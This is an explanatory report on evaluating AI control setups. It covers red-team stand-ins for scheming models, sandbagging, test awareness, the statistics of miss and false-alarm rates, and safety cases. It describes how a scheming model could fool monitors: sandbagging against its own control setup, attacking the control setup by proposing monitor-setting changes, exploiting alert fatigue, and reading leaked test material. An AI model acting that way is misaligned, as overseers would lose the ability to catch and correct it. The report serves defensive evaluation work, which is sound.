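The five hacking groups are real, so the researchers could compare their agents with them. But a control evaluation has no record of a confirmed schemer to compare with its stand-in, and the stand-in could be wrong in several ways at once.

An emulated adversary could be too weak. A model trained to be helpful and honest may refuse to act as the adversary or make only a half-hearted attempt. A person will usually be more willing, but can't read a whole codebase in minutes or match the model's volume of work. In both cases, the control setup stops more harm in the test than it would against a real scheming model.

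The stand-in could also be too strong, often because the test lets it retry. A red team can try 50 plans, see how each one does and report the best. If that plan succeeds 30% of the time and the average plan 5%, a deployed model that had to choose without practice might succeed much closer to 5% of the time. It might also lose its access after one failure, whereas the red team can start again. Evaluators can reduce this advantage by letting the red team practise only on a setup that differs from the final one, or by counting only its first attempt.

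An emulated adversary as capable as a scheming model could still behave differently. Evaluators choose its goal, and a real scheming model might have one they never considered. Shaffer Shane and colleagues summarise a related criticism of scheming experiments, that the model may only be playing the evil AI its instructions suggest. A model in that role could draw on fiction and behave more dramatically than one with its own goal and a reason to stay unnoticed. Testing a monitor against it would then make the monitor look more effective than it is.

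A less damaging criticism in the same list is that experiments often show what a model can do when prompted, not what it is inclined to do. That is a serious flaw in a study of whether models scheme, but a control evaluation assumes the inclination and needs to test capability. Even a perfect control evaluation therefore leaves open how likely the model is to scheme.

### When the model suspects a test

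Casper and Mindermann report that models can now often tell when they are being tested. The consequences depend on which part of the evaluation the model is in.

Evaluators may want to see how a model behaves without hostile instructions, for instance whether it tampers with anything during ordinary billing work. Test awareness undermines this kind of test the most. If the model recognises 90 tests out of 100 and behaves well in those because it recognises them, only the other ten show how it behaves when it doesn't know it is being tested. Drawing the tasks from the company's real work makes them harder to recognise. Evaluators can also check how recognisable the tests are by giving a model a mixture of real and test tasks and asking it to sort them. If it does no better than chance, that is mildly reassuring, though a model could pretend not to know.

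A model instructed to attack already knows that it is playing a part, so disguising the test is less important. The danger is that it will sandbag, or deliberately underperform to hide an ability. If the operators use the suspect model to attack its own control setup, a scheming model would have a reason to fail, because its failure would persuade them that the setup was safe.

Evaluators can check for this by planting flaws. They could build ten copies of the billing setup, plant one known weakness in each, and count how many the attacker exploits. If it exploits nine, it is at least competent, and its failure against the real setup is some evidence that the setup is secure. If it exploits only three, whether from inability or reluctance, evaluators should distrust a good result on the real setup. The check isn't conclusive, because a capable model might recognise the planted flaws and not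 reveal a real one. People and unrelated models should therefore attack the setup too. They may be less skilled, but they have no obvious reason to miss the same flaws.

### How strong should the opponent be?

With so little known about how a scheming model would behave, many evaluators prefer to face the setup with the strongest opponent they can find and tell that opponent how the defence works. The case for this extends the earlier point that the lowest detection rate on a list can matter more than the average. Suppose the model has three plans available, and the setup stops them 95%, 80% and 40% of the time. Nobody knows which plan the model would prefer, but the chance of stopping it can't be lower than the rate for the worst one:

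chance of stopping the model ≥ lowest stopping rate among its plans

A strong adversary looks for that lowest rate. Once it finds the 40%, the operators have a minimum that doesn't depend on any theory of the model's goals.

Critics can reply that the result exaggerates the danger. The incidents so far don't look like the work of a master strategist, and METR thinks routine monitoring could have caught every one on its list. Much of the trouble may not involve hostile aims. According to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, agents "need no independent agenda to cause damage", because an agent with a broad goal and real access can exploit ambiguities in its rules. A company that prepares for a brilliant schemer might send so many of the billing model's changes to human reviewers that it loses most of the model's benefit, while neglecting the clumsier failures that are more likely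 this year. Wagner and Soto faced a similar problem in security research. They tested one attack on one program with one detector, and conceded that this could show that a risk existed but not how large it was.

The critics are right that the 40% isn't a forecast, and multiplying it by the expected number of harmful attempts would not give the expected damage. But mild incidents are weak evidence that stronger opponents don't exist, because the incidents come from models that people caught. They are also evidence about past models, and a company that wants its safeguards to last through several generations of models can't rely on the behavior of the current one.

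Operators can answer much of the objection by reporting several opponents side by side. For the billing setup, the results might be:

| Opponent | Harmful actions stopped |
|---|---|
| A fixed script based on known incidents | 90% |
| A model that improvises but doesn't know the defences | 75% |
| A model that improvises and has a full description of the defences | 40% |

The first row is the best guide to failures like those already on record. The drop from 75% to 40% shows how much of the protection depends on keeping information about the monitor from the model. If the billing model can't read the monitor's code or settings, the operators may decide that the middle row applies and focus on keeping both hidden. If the model helps to maintain the monitor, they have to plan for the bottom row. The opponent should have the information, access and number of attempts that the deployed model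 could have. Testing with an opponent that has more, such as a tester who can read the reviewers' private messages, exaggerates the danger.

The weight given to the bottom row should also depend on what the model could damage. If the worst outcome is a batch of wrong invoices that the company can correct, the company can reasonably budget mainly for likely failures. The worst case should count for more when the harm is severe and permanent, because the company can't use the first incident to learn how strong its opponent is.

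A test against the strongest available opponent can still be too optimistic. If the red team had never found the third plan in the example, it would have reported 80% as the minimum. The true minimum is at or below the lowest rate anyone has found, and the gap is likely to be widest when the deployed model is more capable than whoever plays the adversary. Operators should therefore repeat the evaluation whenever they deploy a stronger model or can get one to play the attacker.

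## How many tests and how many false alarms does a trustworthy result need?

If a red team attacks the billing setup 20 times and fails every time, the setup could still be missing one attack in ten. A setup with that miss rate would stop all 20 attacks about 12% of the time. Operators need to know how many tests it takes to rule out a given miss rate. They also need to know how often the setup raises an alert over harmless work, because reviewers who spend the day on false alarms won't get to the real attacks.

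### What 300 clean tests support

Call the miss rate p, and assume that the tests are independent, so that the result of one doesn't help predict the result of another. The chance of seeing no miss in n tests is then

(1 − p)ⁿ

The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%. A higher miss rate would produce a clean run less than one time in 20, so the testers reject it. Solving the equation gives a bound of about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. The bound rises if the setup misses anything:

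| Independent tests | Upper bound with no misses | With one miss | With two misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.7% | 6.2% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% | 2.1% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

Three hundred tests with no misses support the claim that the miss rate is below 1%. With one miss, the testers would need about 475 tests to support the same claim.

Testers have to count every run. A setup that misses exactly 1% of attacks has about a 5% chance of catching all the attacks in a run of 300. If testers start over after each miss and report only the clean run, they have about an even chance of getting one within 14 runs, even though the setup hasn't changed.

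Good setups also often fail small tests. A setup that misses one attack in 200 has half the miss rate that the 1% standard allows, but it would get through 300 tests without a miss only 22% of the time. In 1,000 tests, up to four misses still support a miss rate below 1%, and the same setup would pass about 44% of the time.

Whether a 1% bound is good enough depends on the harm. Over 1,000 attempts, it allows ten successful attacks, which the billing company could accept if each produced a wrong invoice. If each stole the customer database, the operators might want a bound of one in 10,000, which takes 30,000 clean tests. Software can run that many short tests, but nobody can think of 30,000 different attacks.

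### Thirty variants of ten attacks

Red teams usually get a large number of tests by writing a few attacks and varying the details. A red team could write ten attacks on the billing setup and make 30 variants of each by changing the customer's name, the amount and the file. These 300 tests aren't independent, because the monitor will probably catch all 30 variants of an attack or miss them all, depending on whether it recognises the attack. In the extreme case, the 300 results are only as informative as ten independent tests, and the upper bound is 26%.

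Survey statisticians have the same problem when they interview several people in one household. Their usual correction is

effective number of tests = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1)r)

where m is the number of variants of each attack and r is the correlation between their results, from 0 (independent) to 1 (always the same). For 300 clean tests made from ten attacks:

| Correlation between variants | Effective number of tests | Upper bound on the miss rate |
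|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 1% |
| 0.1 | 77 | 4% |
| 0.5 | 19 | 14% |
| 1 | 10 | 26% |

Testers can't estimate r from a clean run, because they need some misses to see whether the misses cluster. They could estimate it on an older monitor that missed some attacks, though the new one might behave differently. Using more attacks with fewer variants of each is safer. With 100 attacks, three variants of each and a correlation of 0.5, the same 300 tests are equivalent to 150 independent tests, and the upper bound on the miss rate is 2%.

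Even 300 entirely different attacks say nothing about kinds of attack the red team left out. If they were all changes to invoices, the operators have learned nothing about attempts to copy customer records. When a share s of future attacks is of the tested kind, the most the operators can conclude is

overall miss rate ≤ 0.01s + (1 − s)

If one in ten future attacks is of an untested kind, the limit is 10.9%, and nearly all of it comes from the untested attacks. An adaptive adversary would choose the untested kind every time, so the operators would have no limit.

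### Why most alerts are false

A monitor can catch nearly every harmful action and still raise alerts that are almost all false. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) introduces the problem with a medical example. A test is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people, and one person in 10,000 has the disease. In a population of a million, the test identifies 99 of the 100 sick people but also flags about 10,000 healthy ones, so someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill. The base-rate fallacy is the mistake of ignoring how rare the disease is.

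Axelsson then imagined a small computer network with a couple of dozen users, whose machines write a million log records a day. He grouped these records into 100,000 events, two of which were intrusions. If a detector wrongly flags one harmless event in 1,000, it raises 100 false alarms a day, so only about 2% of its alarms would be real even if it caught every intrusion. For two-thirds of its alarms to be real, a detector that catches every intrusion would need a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000. At that rate, catching only 70% of intrusions would reduce the share of real alarms only from 66% to 58%. Axelsson concluded that intrusion detection is limited by how well a detector suppresses false alarms rather than how well it recognises intrusions.

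The same arithmetic applies to an AI deployment. Suppose that copies of the billing model take a million actions a day, ten of them harmful, and that the monitor catches 99% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. Then

share of alerts that are real = 9.9 ÷ (9.9 + 1,000) ≈ 1%

| False-alarm rate | False alerts a day | True alerts a day | Share of alerts that are real |
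|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 9.9 | 1% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 9.9 | 9% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 9.9 | 50% |
| 0.0001% | 1 | 9.9 | 91% |

Improving detection from 99% to 100% would give reviewers one more true alert every ten days, while cutting the false-alarm rate from 0.1% to 0.01% would remove 900 false alerts every day.

Overall accuracy is a useless measure here, because a monitor that never raised an alert would classify 99.999% of the model's actions correctly. When intrusions are this rare, the absence of an alarm is nearly always correct, however bad the detector, which Axelsson calls the base-rate fallacy in reverse.

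The least certain number in the example is the ten harmful actions a day. Axelsson admits that he assumed his own base rate, and the rate for a scheming model can also only be assumed. Ten a day might be reasonable for mistakes and outsiders tricking the model, but a model that schemes rarely and carefully might take a harmful action only once a month. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, reviewers would then work through about 30,000 false alerts for each real one.

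Axelsson compared his requirement with published tests of intrusion detectors. Several had false-alarm rates 10 to 1,000 times too high, although a few came close to meeting it. More than two decades later, Erbacher (2022) found in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* that people in the field still had no clear idea how low a "low" false-alarm rate has to be. Google's insider-threat detector, Facade, showed that very low rates are possible in some settings, but achieving them means letting more attacks through.

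### A budget of 200 alerts

That price is worth paying when reviewers are short of time. Say the billing company's reviewers can examine 200 alerts a day. The monitor raises about 1,010, so they get through a fifth of them. If they choose at random, they see about two of the ten harmful actions:

usable detection rate = detection rate × share of alerts reviewed

The monitor's detection rate is 99%, and the usable rate is 20%.

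Most monitors give each action a suspicion score and raise an alert above some threshold, so the operators can trade detection for fewer false alarms. The trade might look like this:

| Threshold | Harmful actions flagged (of 10) | False alerts | Share of alerts reviewed | Harmful actions reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | 9.9 | 1,000 | 20% | 2.0 |
| Low | 8.5 | 400 | 49% | 4.2 |
| High | 7.0 | 190 | 100% | 7.0 |
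| Very high | 4.0 | 20 | 100% | 4.0 |

The monitor is more than three times as useful at a 70% detection rate as at 99%. As long as lowering the threshold means a smaller share of alerts are real, the best setting produces just as many alerts as the reviewers can check in a day. Reviewers can get the same result without choosing a threshold by checking actions from the highest score down until they run out of time.

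Doubling the staff to handle 400 reviews a day would let the company use the low threshold and see about 8.3 of the day's ten harmful actions instead of seven. The gain is small because the remaining harmful actions look more like ordinary work and sit among many more false alerts.

A control evaluation should report the detection rate at the number of alerts the company can review. The same monitor could have a detection rate of 99% with no limit on alerts and 70% when alerts are capped at that number.

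Even the figure of seven assumes that reviewers recognise every harmful action they look at. At the high threshold 96% of the alerts are false, and people may stop taking them seriously. Axelsson found no experiments on this in computer security, but studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and large ships suggested to him that most people would lose faith in an alarm once half its warnings were false. He also repeats old advice that intruders should strike during working hours, when staff are used to false burglar alarms and less likely to respond. The equivalent for the billing company is the day the invoices go out, so the operators should measure false alarms on that day as well as on quiet ones.

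One way to stay within the review budget is to have a second, slower AI monitor check all 1,010 alerts before any person does. If it dismissed 90% of the false ones and kept 95% of the true ones, reviewers would receive about 109 alerts, including 9.4 of the ten harmful actions, and would have time for all of them. This depends on the two monitors not sharing a blind spot. The harmful actions that the second monitor dismisses may also be the best disguised, so the operators would have to test it on well-disguised ones.

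Some alerts don't need a person. The setup could have a different model redo the job, which would delay one harmless action in 1,000. Axelsson's argument applies fully only when each alarm takes up someone's attention. Operators therefore have good reason to reserve human review for responses where a mistake would be expensive, such as shutting the model down on invoice day.

### How much harmless activity does a test need?

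The rule of three applies to false alarms too. Suppose evaluators give the monitor 100 harmful actions and 100 harmless ones, and it flags 99 of the harmful actions and none of the harmless ones. Every alert in the test was real, but 100 harmless actions without a false alarm support only the claim that the false-alarm rate is below 3%. At 3%, the deployed monitor would raise 30,000 false alerts a day. A monitor with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would have a 90% chance of raising no false alarms in this test. To support a rate below 0.001%, at which half the alerts in the billing example would be real, the evaluators need about 300,000 harmless actions without a false alarm.

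Harmless actions are plentiful, so the evaluators can measure the false-alarm rate by running the monitor over a day of the billing model's real work and counting the alerts. If the monitor raises about 1,000 alerts in a million actions, they know the rate to within about 6%, provided the day was typical. Someone should check a sample of the alerts in case some are real, but when harm is this rare, nearly all of them are false.

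Testers who make up the ordinary activity can't rely on the count of false alarms, as with the artificial data on insiders. In the classic example, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory compared experimental intrusion detectors for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, in two evaluations in 1998 and 1999. For privacy and security, the laboratory generated both the attacks and the ordinary traffic, imitating an Air Force base. Half of each detector's score depended on its false alarms. In *Testing Intrusion Detection Systems*, a critique published in 2000, McHugh objected that the laboratory had given no evidence that a detector would raise false alarms about as often on the artificial traffic as on real traffic.

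McHugh had reason to doubt it. Real networks carry a lot of harmless traffic that looks like an attack, such as the floods of packets that badly written software sends by accident. As far as he could tell from the published record, the laboratory had not considered including any. The test traffic was also surprisingly light, which gave detectors fewer chances to raise a false alarm. He estimated a few tens of kilobits per second for a base with supposedly hundreds of workstations, while a single university building with about 100 workstations averaged 500 kilobits per second.

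The mix of attacks was also unrealistic. The laboratory used 64 probes, in which an attacker looks around for weaknesses, and 247 attacks of three other kinds. In real life probes were by far the most common, so the overall detection rate was unlikely to match performance in the field. A detector that caught 90% of probes and half of the other attacks would catch 58% of all attacks in the laboratory, but 86% on a network where nine in ten attacks were probes.

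Lincoln Laboratory aimed most of the attacks at a few machines. McHugh pointed out that a developer could have done better just by ignoring the rest of the network, though he did not accuse anyone of doing so.

He was careful about how much this proved. He answered "Perhaps and perhaps not" when considering whether the artificial set-up mattered, since many good experiments are contrived. But he thought it was up to the experimenters to show that it didn't affect the result, for example with a small pilot study. He worked only from published material, so the laboratory may have had answers to some of his points. He acknowledged that the laboratory had made the only large-scale attempt at an objective comparison.

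Axelsson also noticed that the detectors caught a much smaller share of new attacks but didn't raise more false alarms. The fall in detection is to be expected, because the test's bound holds only for the attacks sampled. Axelsson suspected that false alarms hadn't increased because the laboratory had changed the attacks between the training data and the test data but left the ordinary traffic much the same. He couldn't check, because US export restrictions kept him from getting the data. Operators of the billing model can avoid this problem by measuring false alarms on weeks that the monitor's engineers haven't seen, including one when the work changes, such as during a product launch.

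### MITRE's 2025 round

When MITRE added harmless activity to its product tests in 2024, it also began recording how many alerts each product raised. According to Palo Alto Networks, the detection tests included 20 harmless actions and the blocking tests included 30. By the rule of three, handling all 50 correctly would show only that a product's false-alarm rate is below 6%. That limit is thousands of times too high to be reassuring on a busy network.

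The sample was still big enough to identify the worst products. William Booth, who ran the evaluations, said that some vendors with 100% detection also had a 90% false-positive rate, according to CyberScoop's *Latest round of MITRE ATT&CK evaluations put cybersecurity products through rigors*. Forrester found that one product raised more than a million alerts over three attack scenarios. At a minute per alert, one person would need about eight years of full-time work to read them. The number of high- or critical-severity alerts ranged from under ten to over 5,000 across products.

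For the 2025 round, whose results came out that December, MITRE imitated Scattered Spider, a criminal group known for tricking staff into giving it access, and Mustang Panda, a Chinese state-sponsored espionage group. MITRE (2025) says it changed the detection tests to favour alerts that analysts can act on, partly to reduce alert fatigue. Eleven vendors took part, down from 19 in 2024.

One of the seven blocking tests consisted entirely of harmless activity, so anything a product blocked was a mistake. Products from Cybereason, Cynet and Sophos all blocked something. The detection tests again showed large differences in the number of alerts. Forrester singles out five vendors, whose results on the two measures don't line up:

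| Vendor | Alerts in each detection scenario | Blocked harmless activity |
|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike | A handful | No |
| ESET | A handful | No |
| Cybereason | A handful | Yes |
| Trend Micro | Hundreds | No |
| Sophos | Hundreds | Yes |

A short list of alerts therefore doesn't guarantee that a product leaves harmless work alone, nor does it mean that the product detected less of the attack. Forrester explains that some products combine related alerts into one case, and that many of the hundreds of alerts from Sophos and Trend Micro were of low or medium severity, so customers might never see some of them. Combining alerts would also help the billing company's reviewers. If a new invoice template set off 600 of the day's 1,000 false alerts, they could deal with all 600 as one case, though they would have to make sure that no harmful change was among them.

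MITRE didn't publish the result most relevant to AI control. In one blocking test, the attacker targeted the organisation's identity provider, the service that confirms users' identities when they log in to other systems, and changed which outside parties it trusts. Administrators also make such changes as part of their job, and MITRE dropped the test because the legitimate changes were hard to tell from the malicious ones.

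Leaving out those tests was fair to the vendors, since a product can't score well on a distinction that the testers can't draw themselves. McHugh had made the same point about the DARPA tests, arguing that intent can't be detected, so testers and developers have to agree beforehand on what counts as an attack. But attackers can still use the method, and a score calculated from the other tests doesn't reflect that. Much of what a scheming billing model could do would be just as hard to distinguish from legitimate work. Control evaluators who drop such actions would be removing the hardest part of the problem. They should instead list them separately, as actions that the monitor can't judge from the logs, and look for a safeguard that doesn't depend on distinguishing malicious actions from legitimate ones. For example, they could require a person to approve every change to permissions, which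 is practical if such changes are rare.

### Why three vendors withdrew

Microsoft, SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks took part in 2024 but not in the 2025 round. All three said in similar terms that they wanted to concentrate on developing their products. Microsoft, which had used its 2024 results in advertising, also mentioned its internal security programme, the Secure Future Initiative.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Pull Out of MITRE Evaluations Test* (2025) collected other explanations. Charles Clancy, MITRE's chief technology officer, agreed that taking part uses a lot of vendors' time and staff. He added that MITRE makes the test harder each year and doesn't always get the balance right. He also said MITRE had let a yearly forum lapse where vendors helped set the test's aims. Vishal Santharam, a product manager at the software company ManageEngine,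 pointed to the new alert counts and the addition of cloud systems. Igal Gofman, a director of engineering at CrowdStrike, thought the tests had become "vendor theater", with companies spending heavily on publicity instead of security.

Santharam's explanation is the most worrying for test designers, because it suggests that measuring false alarms properly drives participants away. The timing fits, since the three vendors left after the first round that counted alerts, but the evidence is weak. None of the three gave this as their reason, and CrowdStrike, which had missed the 2024 round, came back for the stricter one. SecurityWeek's *MITRE Posts Results of 2025 ATT&CK Enterprise Evaluations* (2025) reports that several of the remaining vendors still advertised 100% detection or protection in particular categories.

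Whatever the reason, the withdrawals make the results harder to use. The 11 vendors chose to take part, so their average is weak evidence about products in general, and a change in the average between 2024 and 2025 could come from the change in participants. Clancy also warns against comparing one year with another, because each round imitates different attackers.

MITRE has been trying to win vendors back. Before the 2025 results came out, it was planning a 2026 enterprise round and inviting vendors to join forums and advisory councils, Trifiletti reports in *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations*. In February 2026 it set up an advisory council for all of ATT&CK, according to Poireault. No results from a 2026 enterprise round had appeared by early December, though the previous two sets also came out in December. In May, the security company Field Effect (2026) announced that it was taking part in MITRE's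 2026 evaluations but didn't name the round. It may have meant a different series, since MITRE lists the company as a participant in its 2024 test of managed security services, in which the vendor's own staff watch the customer's network.

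## How could the methods be combined, and what could the results support?

A company that hands its work to AI agents has to test its own control setup, and no single method covers everything it needs to know. Suppose a company sells appointment software to clinics. Thirty AI agents write the code, test it and deploy it about 80 times a day, while a few engineers review what the monitor flags. The company has three critical assets: the clinics' patient records, the signing key that marks a release as genuine, and the control setup itself, meaning the logs, the monitor's settings and the agents' permissions.

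The company could combine four methods:

| Method | What it can show | When | Who runs it | What they record | What a failure triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marker tests | Whether the safeguards still function | After every change, and hourly | Software that the operations team maintains | Each log entry, alert and response, with its time | Undo the change; recheck all work since the last pass |
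| Path review | Whether every known route to a critical asset is watched | Monthly, and when permissions change | Security engineers who don't manage the agents | Each route and the safeguards on it | Close the route; search the logs for past use |
| Joint exercise | Whether staff respond | Quarterly, with an unannounced drill in between | Attackers and defenders from the staff, with a referee | When staff noticed, decided and acted, and what delayed them | Change the procedure; restrict the agents until a new drill succeeds |
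| Independent test with an adaptive opponent | Whether the setup holds against someone who has studied it | Yearly, and before a stronger model or wider permissions | An outside team | Every attempt, its result, and the useful work lost | Postpone the new model or cut permissions; let the team attack again |

The intervals are a matter of judgement. They depend mainly on how quickly the thing under test changes and how much the test costs.

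### A year of tests

The company starts with 36 marker actions, each of which should set off a known response. When one fails, the safeguard could have broken at any time since the last successful run, so the lack of alerts since then is not evidence that nothing went wrong. Hourly tests leave the engineers three or four deployments to recheck, while weekly tests could leave them 560. If a marker fails right after an update, the obvious response is to undo the update. If it fails when nothing has changed, the person on duty should stop the agents from deploying until someone can explain the failure.

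For the path review, the security engineers draw a graph from the current permission records and find 23 routes to the three assets. Two of the routes have no safeguard monitoring them. One runs through a backup service that keeps copies of patient records, and the other runs through an old build server that can still use the signing key. The permissions that allow these two routes are no longer needed, so the company removes them and searches its logs for signs that an agent ever used them.

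The other 21 routes depend on nine monitored steps, but the 36 markers test only seven of these. The review had therefore relied on two safeguards that nobody had tested. The operations team writes four more markers, bringing the total to 40.

In the joint exercise, the monitor reports on a Friday evening that an agent has asked to use the signing key outside a planned release. The engineer on duty takes 50 minutes to suspend the agents because doing so would delay an urgent repair for a clinic, and she thinks only the head of engineering can approve that. The company then states in writing that the engineer on duty can suspend the agents, and adds a way to block the key without stopping their other work. Six weeks later, in an unannounced drill with a different scenario, another engineer acts in 12 minutes. That may still be too slow to protect the patient records, which an agent could copy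 in five minutes, so the company makes suspension automatic for those records.

The outside team comes last, because it would be an expensive way to discover a forgotten build server. It receives a full description of the setup and makes 20 attempts on each asset, with a referee ready to intervene:

| Asset | Attempts | Stopped in time |
|---|---|---|
| Signing key | 20 | 20 |
| Patient records | 20 | 18 |
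| Control setup | 20 | 12 |

The defenses stop 83% of attempts overall, but an opponent that knew these results would target the control setup, which stops 60%. Most of the successful attempts there began with a change to the monitor's settings that an agent had proposed. The company no longer lets agents propose such changes, which disrupts little work because they are rare. The team then makes 20 new attempts, and the setup stops 19 of them.

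### Which sentence each result licenses

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe, so test results alone don't make one. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticises a safety case for AI that rests a claim about cyberattacks directly on evidence, without an argument to connect the two. The software company would make the same mistake if it concluded that its setup would catch a scheming model just because all 40 marker tests raised alerts. It would also have to show that a scheming model's actions would resemble the markers, and they probably wouldn't, because the company made the markers easy to recognise.

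| Result | What the company can write | What it can't write |
|---|---|---|
| All 40 marker tests raised alerts | "On 1 December, these 40 planted actions raised the alerts they should." | "The setup would catch a scheming model." |
| All 21 remaining routes have a safeguard | "Every route we know of passes at least one monitored step." | "An agent can't get around the monitors." |
| Staff acted within 12 minutes in an unannounced drill | "The engineer on duty recognised this alert and knew how to respond." | "Staff will stop any attack within 12 minutes." |
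| The setup stopped all 20 attempts on the signing key | "An informed outside team failed 20 times to misuse the key." | "No model could misuse the key." |

Even the last result is compatible with a miss rate of up to about 14%, and that limit applies only to attacks like the ones the team tried. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) separates claims that assert safety directly from claims that safety holds only within constraints. The sentences in the middle column are closer to the second type, which makes them easier to defend.

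Together, the methods can support a larger claim. The path review shows where the safeguards are, the marker tests show that they work, and the drill shows that an alert leads to a response. The outside team tries to get past all the safeguards together. The company might then write, "While the agents use the current model and the permissions listed on 1 December, we consider the risk to patient records acceptable." It would have to explain the two attempts that succeeded. Perhaps a limit on downloads kept each of them to one clinic's records. Tests cannot determine whether losing one clinic's records is acceptable, because that is a judgement about harm.

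Feakins and colleagues think that safety cases for AI depend too heavily on tests of a finished system. In their aerospace comparison, engineers trust an engine because of the decisions they made throughout its design, and tests such as simulated bird strikes are only one step. This applies well to the software company, where removing the build server's access to the signing key improved safety more than monitoring that route would have. It also supports a stronger claim, that the build server can't use the key. Engineers can't yet specify a model's aims the way they specify a turbine blade, but they can decide what the model can access.

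Some critics doubt that companies should write safety cases at all. As Feakins and colleagues recount, the AI safety researcher Greenblatt argues that the format harms people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Safety engineers similarly worry about "paper safety", in which the document becomes a bureaucratic exercise that confirms what its writers already believed. Feakins and colleagues answer that in a proper safety case, developers collect evidence about risks from the start of development until the system's retirement. People ought to use safety cases this way, but a company under pressure to release a product could still write the conclusion first.

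One protection is to list the objections beside the argument. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* does this in a table of "defeaters", objections that could undermine part of its case. One defeater is that two claims rest on the same stand-in evaluation method. The software company has a comparable weakness, because all four of its methods start from the same list of three assets. If the list omits an asset, such as the account that pays for the company's cloud servers, every test will omit it too.

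Another defeater is that employees may change their behaviour in unforeseeable ways as they go on using AI agents. The table lists this one as open, and as one that more evidence or better arguments can't settle. The company could list it the same way and keep running drills.

Results also stop applying when the setup changes. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) recommend attaching explicit conditions to each finding and withdrawing it automatically when they no longer hold. They warn that a newly enabled tool or a relaxed filter can change the risk even if the model stays the same. If the software company adopts a stronger model in February, it can rerun the marker tests within the hour, and the path review still applies as long as the permissions are unchanged. The outside team's result lapses, because the new model may be a more capable attacker than the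 one the team imitated. An engineer could approve every deployment until the team returns, but that would be slow, so the company has a reason to book the outside test before it switches models.

### Tests that cause harm of their own

An attack on a live system can do real damage even if everyone involved means well. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that models under test reached the systems of outside organisations from environments that should have been closed off. The company concluded that checking every internet connection beforehand and monitoring the logs in real time would have helped reveal the problem sooner. Muncaster's *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (2026) reports that the company found a fourth case in September.

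The software company should therefore check the test environment before the opponent starts. An engineer can confirm that nothing inside it can connect to an outside address that the company owns. Invented patient records and a dummy signing key make most attempts harmless. If a drill has to use live systems, the referee needs a way to stop it, and the company should agree on a stopping point with everyone who knows about the drill.

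Testers often need powerful accounts, and a forgotten one leaves a new route to the assets. The path review should include test accounts, and the company should set them to expire when the test ends.

Leaked test material is a particular problem when the agents work on the company's own code and documents. If the marker scripts are in the same code store, an agent can read which actions are markers. The outside team's report would help an agent even more, because it lists the attacks that succeeded. The company can treat this material as a fourth critical asset, keep it where the agents have no access, and include it in the path review. If an agent does gain access, it is safest to assume that the tests will no longer surprise the agents. The markers can still show whether the alerts work, but the company should replace any attacks it was holding back for measurement.

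A team may also be tempted to improve the score instead of the setup. Suppose the operations manager's bonus depends on passing every marker test. Three markers keep failing, and the team retires them as "out of date". The report then shows 40 out of 40, but counting the three failures, the score would be 40 out of 43, or 93%. To make this harder, the company can require the security engineers to approve each retirement, and can publish the number of retired tests beside the score.

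Managers can also game an outside test by narrowing its scope. If the company excludes the control setup from the outside team's attempts, the rate rises from 83% to 95% even though no one has repaired anything. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to define their own measures and criteria instead of just validating the company's, and to protect those criteria from gaming.

### An auditor's scope

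Desai (2026) warns in *Schellman CEO* that customers may mistake an outside auditor's favourable report with a narrow scope for an endorsement of the whole system. For example, an auditor hired by the software company to check only its marker tests could honestly report 40 passes. Desai wants assessors to disclose their commercial ties, explain their methods and state what they left out. Her company sells such assessments, so it would benefit from stricter rules on who may carry them out, but the clinics would need these disclosures to interpret the report.

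Brundage and colleagues describe how an audit can correctly assess what it examined and still be wrong about the company as a whole. An auditor may examine the best-behaved system and miss an internal tool with wider permissions. Parts that are safe separately may also be unsafe together. At the software company, an auditor could approve the deployment agents without learning about another team's agent that analyses patient records.

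One auditing proposal defines four assurance levels. At the lower levels, auditors rely more on what the company tells them, and at the highest they could rule out significant deception. The proposal describes the first level as the peak of current practice and recommends the second as a near-term goal for the leading developers. The top two aren't yet feasible. Staff from METR and Apollo Research contributed to the proposal, so it partly reflects the interests of the people who would do the work. Still, it's useful for an auditor to state how much the conclusions depend on the company's word.

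### Banks, developers and two sets of rules

A public authority could oversee tests of AI developers, as one does for banks in the EU. But the EU's interval of up to three years between tests would be far too long, because a developer may replace its models several times in that period. Brundage and colleagues suggest combining periodic in-depth reviews of things that change slowly, such as governance, with extra reviews after a new release or a serious incident and continuous automated monitoring of whatever changes fastest. The software company's programme is structured similarly.

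The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but following it is one way for a developer to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act. As published in 2025, the code asks developers to bring in independent evaluators for models that pose systemic risks, with exceptions, for instance when they can't find anyone qualified. Brundage and colleagues compare the risks that different rules cover and judge that the code fully covers unintended behaviour, in which they include loss of control, while the California and New York laws cover it only partially. Their comparison concerns which risks a developer must consider, and a developer could consider loss of control at length without ever letting an adaptive opponent attack its control setup.

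The United States has so far relied on promises from AI companies. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed an accord with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. The controls should ensure, among other things, that models don't break into technical systems in unintended ways. The accord creates no new legal requirements, though Trump called it morally binding.

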